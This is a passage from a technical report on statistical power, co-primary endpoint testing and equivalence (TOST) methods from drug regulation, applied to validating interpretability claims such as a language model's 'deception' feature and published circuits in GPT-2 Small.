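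If every sample can serve all three tests, the team doesn't have to divide its samples among them and just needs enough for the hardest test. An effect of 0.2 requires about 155 samples for 80% power, and with that many, the other two tests are practically certain to pass. Offen and colleagues similarly point out that if one endpoint in a trial has a much smaller expected effect than the others, a trial large enough to detect it has more than enough power for the rest, so the joint requirement adds little. However, *Method of balanced adjustment in testing co-primary endpoints* warns that the small effect can push the sample size beyond reasonable bounds.

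### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with this tradeoff for decades. For some diseases, they consider a drug effective only if it improves several outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. The usual test for these is the intersection-union test. A migraine trial, for example, may have to show both that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Vaccine trials sometimes have ten or more co-primary endpoints.

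The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges the loss of power in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). In its example, two independent endpoints with 80% power each have a joint power of 64%. The FDA recommends a larger trial with about 90% power for each endpoint, which raises joint power to 81%. It also advises sponsors (the companies running the trials) to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints unless the others are clinically very important.

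Some statisticians favor relaxing the threshold for each endpoint. The fullest statement of this view is the report by Offen and colleagues, a team convened by the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association. They preferred using fewer co-primary endpoints, but where that was impossible, they proposed a modest increase in the significance level.

They argued that the intersection-union test guards against an unrealistic worst case, in which a drug has no effect on one endpoint and an unusually large effect on all the others. One response is to exclude such drugs from the null hypothesis by assuming that no effect exceeds, say, 0.8 standard deviations. But this gains almost nothing in trials with more than about 50 patients per group. Trials of that size are very likely to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, so the worst remaining case is nearly as bad as the original.

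Their other response was to control an average of the false positive rate, using a method that Christy Chuang-Stein and three other members of the team had developed. For two endpoints, the method considers three kinds of ineffective drug: one that fails only the first endpoint, one that fails only the second, and one that fails both. It assumes that any real effect is certain to be detected. It then gives the three cases equal weight and raises the threshold until their average false positive rate is 2.5%.

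For K independent tests, each at level a, a drug that fails m endpoints passes with probability aᵐ. Averaging over every possible combination of failed endpoints gives

average false positive rate = ((1 + a)^K − 1) / (2^K − 1).

With a target of 2.5%, a is about 0.055 for three endpoints and about 0.12 for five. The value for three matches the level Offen and colleagues report.

If F's team used the same method with a 5% target and three independent tests, it would test each criterion at 10.5%. Tests with 80% power at the 5% level would then have 89%, raising joint power from 51% to 71%. But the team would also accept a near-miss like G, which fails only on consistency, up to 10.5% of the time. The average false positive rate across the seven combinations of failed criteria would still be 5%, because only three are near-misses and candidates with the other four would rarely be accepted. If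 most of the false candidates that reach this stage are near-misses, the actual average will be close to 10.5%.

So the method depends on how common near-misses are. In drug development, Offen and colleagues may be right that a treatment rarely has a large effect on one endpoint and none on another. That argument is weaker in interpretability, given near-misses like Li and Subramani's circuits. The team could also get the same 71% joint power at the original threshold by collecting about 34% more data, which is usually much cheaper with prompts than with patients.

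The FDA rejects even small increases. Its guidance says that testing each endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05 "is not acceptable", because this may undermine the interpretation of effects that are each considered critical. Regulators and others had raised more specific objections at a workshop in 2004, which Offen and colleagues tried to answer:

- Sponsors could add endpoints of their own to earn a looser threshold. Offen and colleagues would allow no adjustment for endpoints that the regulator hadn't required.
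- A drug could succeed without reaching the usual significance level on any endpoint. They accepted this, on the grounds that fairly strong evidence on several endpoints is strong evidence collectively.

The first objection is stronger in interpretability, because researchers choose their own criteria. Under the averaging method, F's team could raise its threshold from 10.5% to 20.6% by adding two criteria that almost any feature meets. A feature that failed only the causal test would then pass twice as often.

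The second answer is less convincing than the first, at least for criteria like F's, which are not repetitions of one another.

*Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out that the relaxed threshold also depends on how correlated the tests are. For three endpoints, Offen and colleagues' table gives a threshold of 0.055 with no correlation and 0.037 with a correlation of 0.8. A team that wrongly assumed independence would be using a looser threshold than its own method allows. The ordinary intersection-union test needs the correlation only for planning the sample size.

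After the FDA published a draft of its guidance in 2017, Chuang-Stein and Li (2017) objected in *Changes are still needed on multiple co-primary endpoints* that the standard test loses substantial power with more than two endpoints. They suggested allowing different levels of claim, depending on which endpoints a drug improves. This seems to suit interpretability better than a looser threshold, since readers can see which criteria have support.

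Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, go further and call the current standard unfair. They calculate that two endpoints with a correlation of 0.3 would need a two-sided level of 0.219 for the trial's false positive rate to be 2.5%. That 2.5% applies only to drugs that affect neither endpoint. Each one-sided test would have a level of about 11%, so a drug with a large effect on one endpoint and none on the other would succeed about 11% of the time. Relaxing F's three tests to 0.368 is the same mistake.

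They do have a good argument about rare diseases, where there may not be enough patients for a larger trial. They prefer to test the average effect across endpoints. In their simulations, this had more power than co-primary testing when the drug affected both outcomes equally, but it was also more likely to give a significant result when the drug affected only one.

### Power calculations in interpretability

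Interpretability researchers rarely seem to plan for power. A non-exhaustive search of papers published since 2025 found only one that calculated power before running an experiment, and none that calculated joint power. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the usual practice as sampling a few thousand prompt pairs and a few thousand interventions, then reporting a single number.

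The exception is *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which studies what makes chat models refuse requests. The experiments copy activations between matched requests and measure the change in refusal. From an early analysis of 11 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depended on features outside a set of "moral" directions, because one intervention's effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect (the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect) and another's did not. With 23 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson replaced this with the weaker conclusion that the moral directions carried part of the effect. The paper warns that comparing effects in this way can lead researchers to mistake a difference in statistical power for a difference in kind.

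Reblitz-Richardson also used a power calculation to cancel a larger repeat of an experiment. The original results on Llama-3.1-8B were erratic, but a calculation from saved measurements showed that no feasible sample size would settle the question. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the relevant requests, so an intervention had almost no room to increase refusal. The paper recommends intervening in the opposite direction instead.

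A team testing F could have the same problem. If the model already lies on nearly every prompt, amplifying F can have little measurable effect, and a joint test that requires an effect from amplification will almost always fail. The sample-size formula doesn't account for this, because it treats the standardised effect as fixed and assumes that it can always be detected with enough data.

Asiaee shows how to justify the number of interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at most ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples. Estimating it to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes at most 738 samples. This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop early.

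Asiaee applied these intervals to circuits in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, that identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour recovered by restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run. For a circuit of 13 attention heads with an estimated score of 97.2%, it took 102 samples to certify that the true score was at least 90%, and 357 to certify at least 95%. For a seven-head circuit with an estimated score of 95.9%, it took 118 and 1,545. The evaluations stopped at these sample sizes, which don't guarantee power, but they show how quickly the number of samples needed grows when a circuit only just exceeds the standard.

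The prompts can affect the choice of circuit as well as its score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that drawing new prompts from the same distribution can change which circuit a method finds. A power calculation for an already chosen circuit doesn't account for this variation.

A few thousand independent prompts would give most tests plenty of power, since detecting an effect of 0.2 takes only about 155. Studies are more likely to be short of other units, such as training seeds, datasets or models. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares six model sizes and acknowledges that its negative result about scale could be due to low power. It therefore reports confidence intervals, and notes that its main positive findings are based on 24 to 191 observations, not on the six sizes.

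If F's team tests consistency on six datasets and the standardised effect across datasets is 0.5, the test has about 34% power, or less if the team estimates the standard deviation from the same six results. Joint power cannot exceed the power of this test, and adding prompts to each dataset raises that limit only if it reduces the variation between datasets. The team would need about 25 datasets to reach 80% power on this test alone.

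## How can a study show that an effect is absent or negligible?

Each of F's three criteria requires the team to show that an effect is large enough. Other criteria require showing that an effect is close to zero. Intervention selectivity, which the team may want to add as a fourth criterion, requires that ablating F barely change behaviours other than deception. Circuit faithfulness requires that a circuit running without the rest of the model behave almost like the full model. A non-significant result in a test for a difference doesn't show that there is no difference, because a small study will often give that result even when the difference is large.

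Suppose the team asks the model the same 100 arithmetic questions with and without F. Each answer can go from right to wrong (−1), go from wrong to right (+1), or keep its score (0). If about 9% of the answers change, the standard deviation of these values is about 0.3, so their average has a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. (This and the other calculations below without a named source are worked examples. They use the normal approximation and treat standard deviations as known.)

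A two-sided test at the 5% level then gives a significant result only if measured accuracy changes by at least 5.9 points. If ablating F lowers the model's true accuracy by 5 points, the test misses the drop about 62% of the time. With 25 questions, the measured change would have to be almost 12 points to be significant. A team that counts a non-significant result as a pass can therefore make the criterion easier to meet by collecting less data.

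Negative findings are also difficult to establish with small samples. To conclude from DeLeeuw and colleagues' steering experiments that the "deception" features have no meaningful effect on lying, a researcher would have to show that any effect is smaller than some stated amount.

### From power calculations to two one-sided tests

Drug regulators faced this problem with generic drugs. To sell a copy of an existing drug, a company has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. Companies often tested for a difference and, if they found none, estimated whether the study had enough power to detect a difference that mattered. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the FDA, called this the power approach and compared it with the two one-sided tests procedure, which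 has since replaced it.

The power approach accepts equivalence if two conditions hold:

- A two-sided test at the 5% level finds no significant difference.
- The estimated power to detect a difference as large as the equivalence margin is at least 80%.

The power approach can penalise precise studies. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the study has 10 degrees of freedom (roughly a trial with 12 people). An observed difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 counts as equivalence under the power approach. The same difference with a standard error of only 2 does not, because it is statistically significant.

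The power approach's error rate is also hard to predict. Many users believed that the chance of wrongly accepting equivalence was 5%, the level of the test, and others that it was 20%, one minus the required power. Schuirmann calculated a maximum of 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 10% with 40 and 12% with 100. In very precise studies the rate falls almost to zero, but so does the chance of accepting many products that really are equivalent. When the margin is eight standard errors, the power approach almost never accepts a product whose true difference is 60% of the margin, while the alternative procedure would accept it about 93% of the time.

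That alternative is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). It reverses the usual null hypothesis, so that the study has to provide evidence of equivalence:

1. Before the study, fix a margin Δ. Differences between −Δ and +Δ count as negligible.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is +Δ or higher.
4. Accept equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses, each at the 5% level.

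If D is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the two tests require

(D + Δ)/SE ≥ t and (Δ − D)/SE ≥ t,

where t is the usual one-sided critical value, about 1.645 in a large sample. In the example above, t is 1.81. With a standard error of 6, the upper test gives (20 − 10)/6 = 1.67, so TOST does not accept equivalence. With a standard error of 2, it gives 5, so TOST does. More precision now helps.

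Rearranging the two conditions gives D − t × SE ≥ −Δ and D + t × SE ≤ Δ. The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so TOST accepts equivalence exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. The false positive rate is still at most 5% because TOST is an intersection-union test.

In *Blood Simple?*, Senn (2014) explains the procedure by imagining two regulators. One rejects drugs that deliver too much and may be toxic, the other rejects drugs that deliver too little and may not work, and neither considers the other's decision. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger, whose paper on quality control set out the intersection-union test, thought this story unnecessary because there is only one FDA and the general theorem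 already explains the 5% level. He and Senn agreed that the FDA is inconsistent because it effectively allows a 2.5% risk of approving a new drug that is no better than a placebo but a 5% risk of approving a copy that is not equivalent.

Berger also warned against using the 90% interval as a general recipe. It matches a 5% test in this case, but tests built the same way can be too strict or too lenient in other equivalence problems.

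### The 80% to 125% rule

In a typical bioequivalence trial, healthy volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the original on another, in random order. Researchers take regular blood samples and use them to measure each person's total exposure to the drug (the area under the concentration curve, or AUC) and peak concentration (Cmax). The generic passes on AUC if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since ln 0.8 is −0.223 and ln 1.25 is +0.223.

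This rule requires the whole interval to fit inside the limits. If the standard error on the log scale is 0.05, for example, the interval extends 0.082 on either side of the estimate, so the observed ratio has to be between about 87% and 115%. This is one reason brand and generic drugs differ little on average. RxFiles' *Bioequivalency QandA Links* puts the average difference at about 3–4%, although people often misread the rule as allowing a generic to be 20% weaker than the original.

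When both AUC and Cmax have to pass, each needs its own TOST, which makes four one-sided tests. This puts one intersection-union test inside another, so the company can run all four tests at the 5% level and the chance of approving a product outside the limits on either measure is still at most 5%.

The two one-sided tests in a TOST use the same estimate, and an estimate too high to pass one helps pass the other. Unless the study is too noisy for any estimate to pass both, the two tests never fail together, so their failure probabilities add up. This makes joint power as low as it can be, given the power of each test. To reach 80% power when the true difference is zero, a TOST needs 90% power in each test.

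The two measures then have to pass together. Suppose a trial has 24 volunteers, and the within-person standard deviation on the log scale is 0.2 for AUC and 0.3 for Cmax. The last column assumes that the two estimates are independent:

| True ratio for both measures | Power for AUC | Power for Cmax | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 65% | 63% |
| 95% | 91% | 57% | 52% |

In practice, the estimates are probably correlated because they come from the same blood samples, but joint power cannot exceed the power for Cmax. Even a harmless 5% difference lowers power noticeably, because the estimate tends to fall closer to one of the limits. With 32 volunteers, joint power would be about 81% if the true ratios were 100%.

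### The dispute over more powerful tests

TOST cannot accept equivalence if the standard error exceeds Δ/1.645, because the 90% interval is then wider than the distance between the margins. Its power is therefore close to zero in very noisy studies, even when the two products are identical. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, call TOST biased for this reason. An unbiased test at the 5% level would accept a true claim of equivalence at least 5% of the time, however noisy the data.

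TOST's false positive rate also falls towards zero in noisy studies, well below the 5% that the level allows. Several statisticians designed tests that use more of this allowance by accepting some noisy results that TOST does not. Anderson and Hauck proposed one in 1983, though its true error rate could slightly exceed 5%. Berger and Jason Hsu constructed others in 1996 that kept to the stated level. Brown and colleagues then constructed an unbiased test that accepts everything TOST accepts and more. In one of their examples, where the standard error was 0.55 times the margin, it had almost twice TOST's power to declare identical products equivalent.

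Critics objected to the kind of evidence these tests accept. Schuirmann gave a hypothetical study with p-values of 0.44 for the test against the lower margin and 0.40 for the test against the upper. These results clearly do not rule out a difference in either direction, and TOST's p-value is 0.44. But Anderson and Hauck's test uses the difference between the two p-values, 0.04, as its p-value and accepts equivalence.

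In *The Emperor's New Tests*, Perlman and Wu (1999) tell a fable about a statistician who shows the emperor a new test. The test accepts equivalence when the estimated difference is zero and the standard error is 100,000 times the margin. The emperor objects that nobody could tell anything from such data. Perlman and Wu thought it was a mistake to treat higher power at a fixed level as an improvement in itself. The new tests gain power by accepting more false claims as well as more true ones, even though the worst-case rate of false acceptance stays at 5%. They wrote that if a study is too noisy, the remedy is to collect more observations rather than look for a better test.

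Brown and colleagues had heard similar objections at a conference in 1993. They replied that they had looked for a fundamental reason to rule out such tests and hadn't found one, and that any test that can't accept equivalence when the data are very noisy must lose all its power as the noise grows. They also offered two modified versions. One never accepts equivalence if the estimated difference is outside the margins, and the other never does if the standard error is too large. Both keep most of the gain in power where it is noticeable. Perlman and Wu took the need for these modifications as further evidence that the aim was misguided.

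Berger defended the tests in the 2014 exchange, arguing that the theory was sound and that Perlman and Wu's objections were based on intuition. He added that he and Hsu had suggested their own modifications to remove the counterintuitive results. Senn conceded that accepting equivalence despite an estimate outside the margins could be rational for someone who already believed in equivalence so strongly that a small, cheap study was very unlikely to change their mind. But he could think of no realistic case, and he still preferred TOST. He also rejected the idea that power is the proper basis for judging a test.

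Perlman and Wu's practical advice is convincing when data are easy to collect. If F's team needed to show a change of less than 2 points using about 740 of the arithmetic questions above, the standard error would be 0.55 times the margin. TOST would have 14% power and the most powerful test possible at the 5% level would have 25%, so the team would probably fail with either. Brown and colleagues themselves found that the gain in power is negligible in studies whose power is already above 80%. They saw the new tests as useful mainly when researchers have underestimated how variable the data will be.

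The same dispute extends to intersection-union tests more generally. In 1989 Berger published a test for showing that several averages are all positive, which Perlman and Wu criticise. It has more power than the ordinary rule, but it can conclude that every average is positive when every sample average is negative. The earlier result that no rule beats the intersection-union test doesn't apply to such tests, because it only covers rules under which stronger evidence never turns a pass into a fail. A team that turned to such a test after F failed the ordinary rule could accept F even if it failed every criterion, provided the failures fell in a particular pattern.

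### How many questions F's team needs

Suppose the team decides that ablating F must change accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark by less than 2 points. If the true change is zero, the number of questions that TOST needs for 80% power is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.3 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,900.

The value 1.282 gives each one-sided test 90% power. With 100 questions, the 90% interval extends about 5 points either side of the estimate, so the team cannot pass even if it observes no change. It needs at least 609 questions to have any chance of passing.

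These invented results show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Questions | Observed change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 2 points by TOST? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | −5.9 to +3.9 | no | not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | no | yes |
| 2,000 | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | yes | not shown |
| 20,000 | −0.5 | −0.85 to −0.15 | yes | yes |

In the last row, ablating F almost certainly does some damage, but less than the team decided would matter. The first row is inconclusive. A failed TOST doesn't show that F has a side effect, just as a non-significant difference doesn't show that F has none.

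The figure of 1,900 is optimistic, because ablating a real feature probably has a small effect on arithmetic. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point, which is well within the margin, power falls from 80% to about 42%, and the team needs about 5,600 questions to get back to 80%.

Testing both versions of the model on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the model is right 80% of the time, using different questions for each version would require nearly 7,000 per version. Bioequivalence trials give both drugs to the same volunteers for a similar reason. If the team only wants to rule out a loss of 2 points, it can also drop the test against the upper margin and use about 1,400 questions. That would be reasonable for a claim that ablating F is safe, but it would not establish that F has nothing to do with arithmetic.

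A single benchmark is weak evidence that other behaviours barely change. If the team chooses five benchmarks with the same margin and variability, all five must pass. Reaching 80% joint power then takes about 3,000 questions per benchmark, assuming the tests are independent.

Someone who looked for significant differences instead might well correct the 5% level for the number of benchmarks, and adding benchmarks would then make real damage to any one of them easier to miss. With five benchmarks of 100 questions each, dividing 0.05 by five raises the change needed for significance on a benchmark from 5.9 to 7.7 points.

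Faithfulness needs the same approach. Some published circuit tests use the null hypothesis that the circuit matches the full model, but failing to reject that hypothesis does not establish a match. Asiaee's certificates for circuits in GPT-2 Small come closer to what a faithfulness claim requires. Showing that a circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour is one of the two one-sided tests in a TOST. The other test, for an upper bound, matters only if the score can exceed 100%, for example because the circuit leaves out components that normally suppress the behaviour.

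### Who chooses the margin?

Statistics can show whether a difference is within 2 points, but not whether 2 points is negligible. Schuirmann insisted that experts in medicine and drug absorption should set the margin, not the statistician. Regulators in the United States and Europe adopted limits of 80% and 125%, which Senn describes as generally agreed but arbitrary. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, such as the blood thinner warfarin, RxFiles gives narrower limits of 90% to 112% for AUC.

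The warfarin limits suggest that a margin should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, treats bioequivalence as a decision made by comparing expected losses. His method gives substantially different results from the usual significance tests. Senn was sympathetic to the approach but not to Lindley's choice of losses, and he wanted to add collecting more data as a third option besides accepting and rejecting. F's team can usually collect more data easily, but it has to plan for this in advance, since repeating an ordinary TOST until it passes would raise the false positive rate.

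The team has to know what the claim is for before it can weigh losses. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, argues that confusion about the purpose of bioequivalence trials contributed to several controversies about them. The team could have at least two purposes. If it plans to ablate F in a deployed chat model to make the model more honest, the margin should be the largest loss of arithmetic ability that users would accept in exchange. If it wants to claim that F is specifically about deception, the size of the side effect relative to the main effect matters more. A 2-point change in arithmetic is minor if ablating F reduces deception by 15 points, but not if it reduces deception by 3.

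For the second purpose, the team could require the side effect S to be smaller than a fifth of the reduction in deception, T. It would have to show both that S − 0.2T is below zero and that S + 0.2T is above zero. With a single control behaviour, this is equivalent to requiring the specificity score of Barez and colleagues to exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. This margin has a clear meaning, but the team would still have to justify choosing a fifth.

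Existing variation can also help justify a margin. RxFiles notes that different batches of the same brand-name drug are allowed to vary as much as a generic. Similarly, if harmless rewording of the arithmetic questions changes the model's accuracy by 1 point, it would be odd to call a 1-point change from ablation important. The damage from ablating random directions is a worse guide. If ablating them lowers accuracy by 4 points, a test with a 4-point margin would only show that ablating F does no more harm than ablating a random direction.

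Whatever the grounds for choosing a margin, the team has to fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team that got the interval in the first row of the table, from −5.9 to +3.9, could "pass" by then deciding that 6 points is negligible. Publishing the interval also helps, because readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Bioequivalence trials can rely on a few measurements because, as Senn explains, equal concentrations in the blood plausibly imply equal concentrations everywhere the drug acts, and so equal benefits and harms. Nobody has a comparable measurement for language models. If ablating F leaves arithmetic, translation and coding almost unchanged, that is only weak evidence about its effect on fiction or medical advice. A team can claim selectivity only for the behaviours it tested, so it should test those it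 has most reason to worry about, such as role-play and sarcasm for F.

There is also more reason to expect equivalence from a generic drug, since it contains the same active ingredient as the original. An ablation deliberately removes part of a working system, so near-zero side effects are less plausible before testing. If most candidate features do have side effects, a given false positive rate will produce more false claims of near-zero side effects for every true one.

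Averages can also hide changes. In the arithmetic example, 9% of the answers change even when average accuracy stays the same. If the questions that the model newly gets wrong all involve negative numbers, ablating F has damaged a specific ability, but average accuracy would still pass TOST. Drug researchers have similarly argued about whether to require equivalence for individual patients as well as on average. F's team could set a separate limit on the share of answers that change. The 9% in this example would exceed a limit of 5%.

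Finally, a benchmark may fail to show damage. If the model gets only 1% of the questions right before the ablation, its accuracy cannot fall by 2 points, and with enough questions the team will almost always conclude from TOST that the change is negligible. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions on which the model is already guessing. The team can check for this by deliberately damaging the model, for instance by ablating many directions at once, and confirming that accuracy on the benchmark falls by more than the margin.

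## Do published circuits pass when their criteria are combined?

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small is one of the most studied, and one of the first that researchers judged by several criteria together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traces this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

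They scored performance by the logit difference, which is how much higher the model rates the right name than the wrong one before it converts its ratings to probabilities. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. In the criteria below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is any set of heads in the circuit:

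- Faithfulness: the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small.
- Completeness: for every K, the gap between the model without K and the circuit without K is small.
- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some K such that removing the head as well as K changes F noticeably.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Completeness is a separate requirement because a circuit can be faithful and still leave out backup heads that are part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

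Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gaps were small for ten random subsets and for each functional group of heads. They then searched for subsets with large gaps by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. In the minimality test, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original score.

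"Interpretability in the Wild" set no thresholds in advance, so its circuit did not formally pass or fail, but the paper says the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. Completeness tests using random subsets and functional groups showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. Under the greedy search, both circuits looked about equally bad.

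A more thorough search makes it harder to pass completeness, which must hold for every subset, and easier to pass minimality, which needs only one suitable subset per head. A researcher who checks fewer subsets is therefore more likely to report that a circuit is complete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) mentions this problem, citing earlier work that recommends removing the whole circuit instead.

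### Six circuits and three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are synthetic. A compiler called Tracr builds small transformers from programs, so the correct circuit is known. One program reverses a list and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

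- IOI, in GPT-2 Small
- greater-than, also in GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73
- induction, in a two-layer model, which repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- docstring, in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

Shi and colleagues defined circuits by their edges (the connections between components) rather than by heads. Their three strict tests compare each circuit with an ideal:

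- Equivalence. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test counts how often each one wins.
- Independence. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. The test measures dependence with a statistic called HSIC, which can detect nonlinear relationships, and compares it with the values obtained after shuffling the scores.
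- Minimality. The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. They divided the 5% level by the number of edges tested, and a circuit fails if any edge turns out to be unnecessary.

In all three, a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis. The caption of the results table describes the tick marks the other way round, as rejections. The text and the p-values in the appendix show that a tick means a pass:

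| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reverse | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Of the four discovered circuits, none passes equivalence, one passes independence, two pass minimality, and none passes all three.

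Shi and colleagues recorded the Tracr circuits as passing the equivalence test because their outputs are identical to their models' by design. Neither ever beats the other, so there were no wins for the equivalence test to count. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful. According to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed that test, and fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from irrelevant ones. If the appendix is right, only one discovered circuit passes minimality, but the table's last column doesn't change.

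### Passing by default

The intersection-union test assumes that a candidate fails at least one criterion until the data show otherwise. The strict circuit tests instead assume that the circuit is ideal, so failing an ideal circuit is a type I error and passing a flawed one is a type II error. If each of the three tests has a level of 5%, an ideal circuit will fail at least one of them at most 15% of the time. But the level doesn't limit how often a flawed circuit passes all three. If a circuit has one flaw, and the relevant test has a 30% chance of detecting it, the circuit passes that test 70% of the time, however strict the other two are.

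Small samples therefore make a circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to retain the null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests but did not study the type II error rate, which here is the chance that a flawed circuit passes.

The table below gives that chance for the equivalence test, newly calculated for this report. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, a 5% significance level and the paper's tolerance of 0.1, and it assumes independent inputs without ties. The flawed circuit beats the model on 70% of inputs (30% would give the same results), and the equivalent circuit beats it on 50%. The last two columns show results for TOST, which puts the burden of proof on the circuit by requiring evidence that the true proportion lies between 40% and 60%.

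| Inputs | Flawed circuit passes the original test | Equivalent circuit passes the original test | Flawed circuit passes TOST | Equivalent circuit passes TOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 67% | over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99% | under 1% | 24% |
| 200 | 10% | over 99% | under 1% | 77% |

With 20 inputs, the original test accepts almost any circuit, good or bad, and TOST accepts none. With more inputs, the original test rejects more flawed circuits and TOST accepts more equivalent ones. By the normal approximation, TOST needs ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5 / 0.1)², or about 214 inputs, to accept a truly equivalent circuit 80% of the time.

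The actual samples were probably much smaller than that. For induction, the appendix gives a size of 40 sequences of 300 tokens. For the other circuits, Shi and colleagues say they used the configuration from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC and used 50 examples for IOI and 100 for greater-than. The reported results fit these sizes. The circuits beat their models on 3% of inputs for induction, 24% for IOI and 7% for greater-than, which could be 1 of 40, 12 of 50 and 7 of 100. The docstring circuit beat its model on 10%.

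All four discovered circuits failed a test that was biased in their favour. Three failed by a wide margin, which is solid evidence that they are not equivalent to their models in the sense tested. The IOI circuit came closer to passing. Its 12 wins out of 50 give a p-value of 0.013, but 14 wins would have given 0.054, and the circuit would have passed as equivalent despite losing to the model on 72% of the inputs.

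The equivalence test also ignores the size of the gap between the circuit and the model. A circuit that recovers 99% of the model's logit difference on every input fails because it scores below the model every time, while a circuit that is far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. To show that a circuit behaves like the model, a team would do better to set a margin for the gap on each input and require most inputs to fall within it.

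### The other two strict tests

The only discovered circuit to pass the independence test was induction, with a p-value of 0.669 from what seem to be 40 observations. That is weak evidence of independence. If the two scores had a true correlation of 0.3, even an ordinary two-sided correlation test on 40 normally distributed pairs would miss it about 53% of the time, and a test that looks for every kind of dependence will often be less sensitive to a simple linear one. The measured HSIC was 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstring alike, and even lower for greater-than, yet only induction passed. (HSIC depends on the scale of the scores, so these values are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that removing the induction circuit left less dependence behind.)

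Nobody can prove exact independence from a finite sample, so this criterion also needs a margin. If the true correlation is zero, TOST would need about 850 inputs for 80% power to show that the correlation lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It would still not test for nonlinear dependence.

Independence also doesn't guarantee the criterion that motivated it, which is that the model can't do the task once the circuit is removed. If the model still got a perfect score on every input without the circuit, its score would be constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The circuit would be unnecessary but could still satisfy the null hypothesis. A researcher should therefore also check that the model's score without the circuit is low.

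The minimality test is less vulnerable to small samples of reference edges, because Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 of them for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. With 1,000 reference edges and the docstring circuit's 37 edges, the test flags an edge unless removing it matters more than removing at least about 87% of irrelevant edges, close to the 90% standard. This calculation treats each edge's measured effect as exact, but that effect is an average over a limited number of inputs.

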